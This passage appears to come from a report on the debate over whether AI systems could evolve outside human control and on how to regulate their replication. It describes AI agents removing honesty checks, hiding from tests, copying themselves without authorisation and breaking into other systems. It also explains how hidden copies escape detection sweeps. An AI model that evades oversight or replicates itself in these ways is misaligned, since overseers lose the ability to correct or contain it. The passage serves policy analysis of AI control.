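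They accept that domesticated AI systems can be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. They claim that the result depends on what the breeders want, even in a competitive market. Flying became much safer over decades of competition between airlines because passengers and regulators demanded safety. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am.

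Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of what happens inside it. Another weakness of the comparison is that plane crashes are public, and investigators can usually find the cause. An AI system that has learned to satisfy its testers may give no sign that anything is wrong, so customers can't punish the company that made it.

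One objection is that an AI that understood how people select could behave well until its release. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is circular, because the AI would have to be selfish already to want to do so. Ofria's digital organisms suggest that selfish motives aren't necessary, since the organisms had no motives yet evolved to look harmless in a test that would otherwise have deleted them. But they were already competing to multiply, and Ofria had only added a filter. The experiment shows that concealment can evolve when people inspect a feral population, but leaves open whether it would evolve if people controlled all the copying.

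### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels warned in *Evolvable AI* that people may soon lose control over which AI systems reproduce. They call AI evolvable when its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They consider this a more important threshold than human-level intelligence, because evolution can make even a simple thing dangerous. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals although it has no intelligence.

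In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control which AI systems reproduce. Current examples include programs that vary the instructions given to a language model, test each version on a benchmark that people chose, and keep the best. In the ecosystem scenario, the systems that persist and spread best survive, and nobody sets the criteria.

Tierra, an artificial world in which short programs competed for memory and processor time, shows what the second scenario can produce. Nobody rewarded cheating there, but *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes how parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive work of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. The hosts evolved resistance, and new parasites then exploited the old ones.

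Müller and colleagues think the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe, but they doubt it is stable. Farmers select cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, and farmers can control cows because humans have more of it. Successful breeding could therefore gradually remove the breeder's advantage.

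In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. People have selected them for strength for decades, and they now far outplay any grandmaster without having become harder to control. He argues that a drive to dominate has to come from either a programmer or thousands of generations of blind selection. He is right that ability doesn't create a motive. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes software and runs commands has skills that would help it escape a restricted environment if anything led it to try. Selecting for those skills makes any later mistake about its aims more dangerous.

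AI could also evolve faster than organisms do, because a system can pass on what it has learned and borrow useful code from elsewhere instead of relying on chance mutations. Müller and colleagues suggest that this might amount to a "major transition", a reorganisation of life on the scale of the first many-celled organisms. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) treats their two scenarios as serious possibilities but does not yet accept that they would amount to a major transition. Growing complexity and teams that act as one unit also appear, on a smaller scale, in ordinary evolution.

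### How close AI is to going feral

*Evolvable AI* describes some current methods as moving towards the ecosystem scenario and gives the Darwin Gödel Machine as a leading example. Boudry thinks this misreads the system. Its agents reproduce mainly by scoring well on benchmarks that people chose, and none reproduces outside the experiment. Quillette published a version of his argument in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later published a short version with a reply.

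He is right that people set the criteria, but the agent that removed the markers used to check its honesty had also survived by those criteria. People can control the test without controlling everything that passes it. Domesticating AI systems by benchmark therefore gives people less control than domesticating dogs, whose owners see them every day.

The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download. *Evolvable AI* argues that control has already dispersed, because copying and modifying such models is cheap and many people select among the results, some for virality or hacking skill. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners bred plants and animals without a central plan, and that breeders with different aims are less likely to converge on one selfish type. By this argument, if some people breed harmful AI, the harm comes from their intentions, not from blind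 evolution. This distinction holds until agents can start copies of themselves without human help, after which the number of owners and their aims no longer matter.

The strongest new evidence that AI systems can copy themselves comes from two experiments cited by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) in *Reply to Boudry*. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and in the other they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry claim only that such copying makes the change to an ecosystem possible, not that it is evolution. Boudry's later response doesn't discuss these experiments.

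Copying itself once would not be enough for an AI system to evolve outside human control. The copies would also have to differ in ways that later copies inherit, find computing power that somebody else pays for, and keep this up for many generations without being shut down. According to The Brighter Side of News, the PNAS paper counts self-maintenance as something people still provide. But self-copying seemed the least realistic step when the comparison with domestic animals first appeared. And people had trained and selected the line of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 throughout its development, so domestication alone did not keep those agents contained.

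### Rare failures and deception

A breeder who fully controls which systems reproduce can still make a mistake. Müller and colleagues argue that tests of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", which means that testers observe what a system does without understanding how it works. Such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails badly in one of every 100,000 tasks on average, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a test of 10,000 tasks will reveal no such failure (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). If customers then give the system a million tasks a day, it will fail badly about ten times a day.

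In his rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and somewhat risky. But he points out that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by their behaviour without knowing anything about genes. That history shows that people can select for docility without understanding its causes, but it is less reassuring about rare failures. Boudry's own paper with Friederich mentions potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous. Copying makes such accidents worse, because a million copies of an AI model all have the same hidden fault, whereas a faulty dog endangers only one household.

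The dispute about deception is partly over what the word means. Müller and colleagues warn that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them gain further abilities, including replication with inherited variation. For Boudry, deception in the biological sense has to benefit the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes spread because the trick works. Whether a deployed chatbot fools a user has no effect on its future copies. It produces deceptive text because people wrote such text, much as it will declare its love in a romantic story.

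This may be true of deployed chatbots, but it is harder to accept for candidates still undergoing selection. A candidate that fools its evaluator leaves more descendants, whether or not it has anything like an interest. Boudry sets a higher standard for a Darwinian explanation, requiring that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on. No one has shown that in commercial AI. He also notes that companies retrain models that appear deceptive, so deception should lower a model's chances. That is correct for the deception they detect. In the earlier example, rule-breakers with a 5 per cent advantage disappeared when people caught 10 per cent of them and spread when people caught 4 per cent.

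### Precaution, and the ban that both sides accept

Müller and colleagues think regulators should act before this evidence is available. They invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, since some experts believe AI could cause society to collapse.

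Boudry replies that people who apply the principle count the dangers of a technology but overlook the harm of doing without it. He blames the principle for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution, caused by burning fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power, and for the suspension of a COVID vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He allows an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks, but he doubts that machine-learning experts are the right people to judge whether AI will develop drives of its own. Both sides seem to overlook that the Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures. Someone who accepts it still has to ask what each restriction would cost.

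Banning the release of self-replicating agents passes that test easily, because few useful products need an agent that copies itself without permission. Boudry endorses the ban, so both sides agree that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous and that people should prevent it. He also finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, through an accident or malice.

They also agree that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, since imperfect control favours the systems that escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. For example, a population of a million feral copies could include 1,000 that can hide from detection software. A sweep that removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones leaves 9,990 ordinary copies and 500 hidden ones. A second sweep leaves about 100 ordinary and 250 hidden. The total has fallen to 350, but the hidden share has risen from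 0.1 to 71 per cent, and the hidden copies will multiply if the sweeps stop.

Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He says parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and domesticated AIs could hunt the feral ones. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research is more pessimistic, because AI and people need some of the same resources and an efficient replicator will eventually divert them. The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while feral AI depends on people for power and hardware, since a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them. An AI system that could maintain itself would not depend on people's survival.

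### Approving each copy

A ban on self-replicating agents would not settle who may copy ordinary ones. The main proposal in *Evolvable AI* is to require a person's approval before an agent is deployed or set up on a new computer. The Brighter Side of News reports that reviewers would also check the origin of *adapters* (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) and of merged models, because both pass traits on to later systems. The other measures it lists are licences, audits, staged releases, and routine tests that would make deception a disadvantage.

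Reviewing every copy would take many people. Suppose a company's agents ask to start 2,000 copies of themselves a day. Three-minute reviews would take 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for 12 or 13 people, and hour-long reviews would take 250 people. The company would be tempted to choose three-minute reviews, but three minutes was too short for reliable judgements when Wen and colleagues tested people on difficult answers. If nearly every request is harmless, reviewers will also get used to approving requests without really checking them. In his story, Hendrycks predicts that managers will then notice that the reviewers never stop anything and remove them.

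A better arrangement would have people approve each new variant and software check that the copies are identical to it. People would then make fewer decisions and could focus on the changes, where new faults come from. This works less well for agents that change constantly.

As another safeguard, people can test a system in isolation and release it only once they understand it. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) expresses doubt that this is enough, because a system prone to deception might trick its testers into releasing it. Isolation protects the outside world during the test, but a sound decision to release the system still depends on a reliable test.

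The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports a more demanding recommendation, that human control over AI reproduction be centralised, absolute and complete. The example of the hidden copies shows why partial control worries the researchers. But complete control is hard to achieve over models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall them. For future models, it would end open release, give one authority power over everyone's AI, and remove the variety among breeders that Boudry regards as a protection.

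### Checking whether a system can evolve

Regulators would also need to know which systems to gate. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose an "evolvability risk assessment" to determine whether the whole system around a model contains a working evolutionary loop. The assessment covers five properties, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry considers domesticated, has at least four of them.

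| Property | In the Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| Creates new copies or instances by itself | Yes, each parent produces a modified child |
| Passes on prompts, memories, tools or code | Yes, through the archive |
| Has a way to vary them | Yes, agents edit their own code |
| Faces selection, for example by rewards, benchmarks or the market | Yes, benchmark scores |
| Can act on its surroundings through browsers, command lines or cloud services | Partly, inside a restricted environment |

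The assessment therefore detects whether a system can evolve, but not whether people control its evolution. A regulator who imposed heavy controls on every system with four properties would restrict much ordinary research. The last property matters most for distinguishing a laboratory experiment from a threat, and the assessment would be more useful if it weighted that property more heavily.

Under Rana and Singh's conditions for release, agents may not acquire cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves unsupervised. Each variant must carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke, and developers must test in advance that they can shut the system down in unfamiliar conditions. Developers of high-impact agents would also keep lineage records of their prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merges. If an adapter turned out to be faulty, the records would show which later systems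 had inherited it.

Rana and Singh don't estimate how much work this would involve. Recording a change takes little effort, but somebody has to read the records, and a system that rewrites itself every few minutes would soon produce more than anyone could keep up with. Their example is Continual Harness, an agent that revises its prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. A review at release would examine a version that no longer exists a day later. Signatures are also limited, because they bind only people who use software that checks them.

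The criteria can also go out of date. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* warns that this can happen to any guidance given to an open-ended system. A safeguard would therefore need people to revise the criteria at set points, as well as check whether the system still follows them. Each review would interrupt the search and lose some of the speed that made automated selection attractive.

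### Waiting between generations

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a simpler rule on 30 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Amodei says that AI can't yet build its successor without people but may be able to soon, and he compares the wait to a control rod that keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

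The wait gives people time to study a model before that model influences the next generation, but they still have to do the checking. They can adopt it without agreeing on whether AI development counts as Darwinian. It also requires far fewer decisions than approving every copy, since frontier models appear a few times a year.

How much the wait slows research depends on how quickly new models arrive. If a company produces a much stronger model every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves it without the newest model's help for 12 per cent of that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days does so for 50 to 75 per cent. If the interval shrank to 30 days, a 60-day wait would always exclude the two newest models. The wait therefore slows research more as development accelerates, which is what Amodei wants. Older models could keep working in the meantime, so research would not stop. The Straits Times cites a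 finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, so the lost help would be valuable.

Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, which suggests that a company can use extra time well. But he calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei wants a law because a company that waits voluntarily while its rivals don't is in the position of Hendrycks's careful developer.

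A law would need to define which models have to wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes Anthropic's own rule as covering newly trained models that advance the frontier, with an exemption for safety work. A company could try to avoid such a rule by training a series of models that each seem to advance the frontier only slightly. It could also label research as safety work even when it makes models more capable. Inspectors would have to look at what the models were actually doing.

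Critics disagree about whether the plan goes too far or not far enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate and argues that the company's effort to lead the industry encourages others to race towards superintelligence. According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei makes the regulator a single point of failure and says nothing about how to keep officials trustworthy. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write rules that keep smaller ones out. The proposal would give officials some discretion, because a qualified agency could extend the wait. They would have much more under the centralised control that the evolutionary biologists recommend, because one authority could block any copy of any system.
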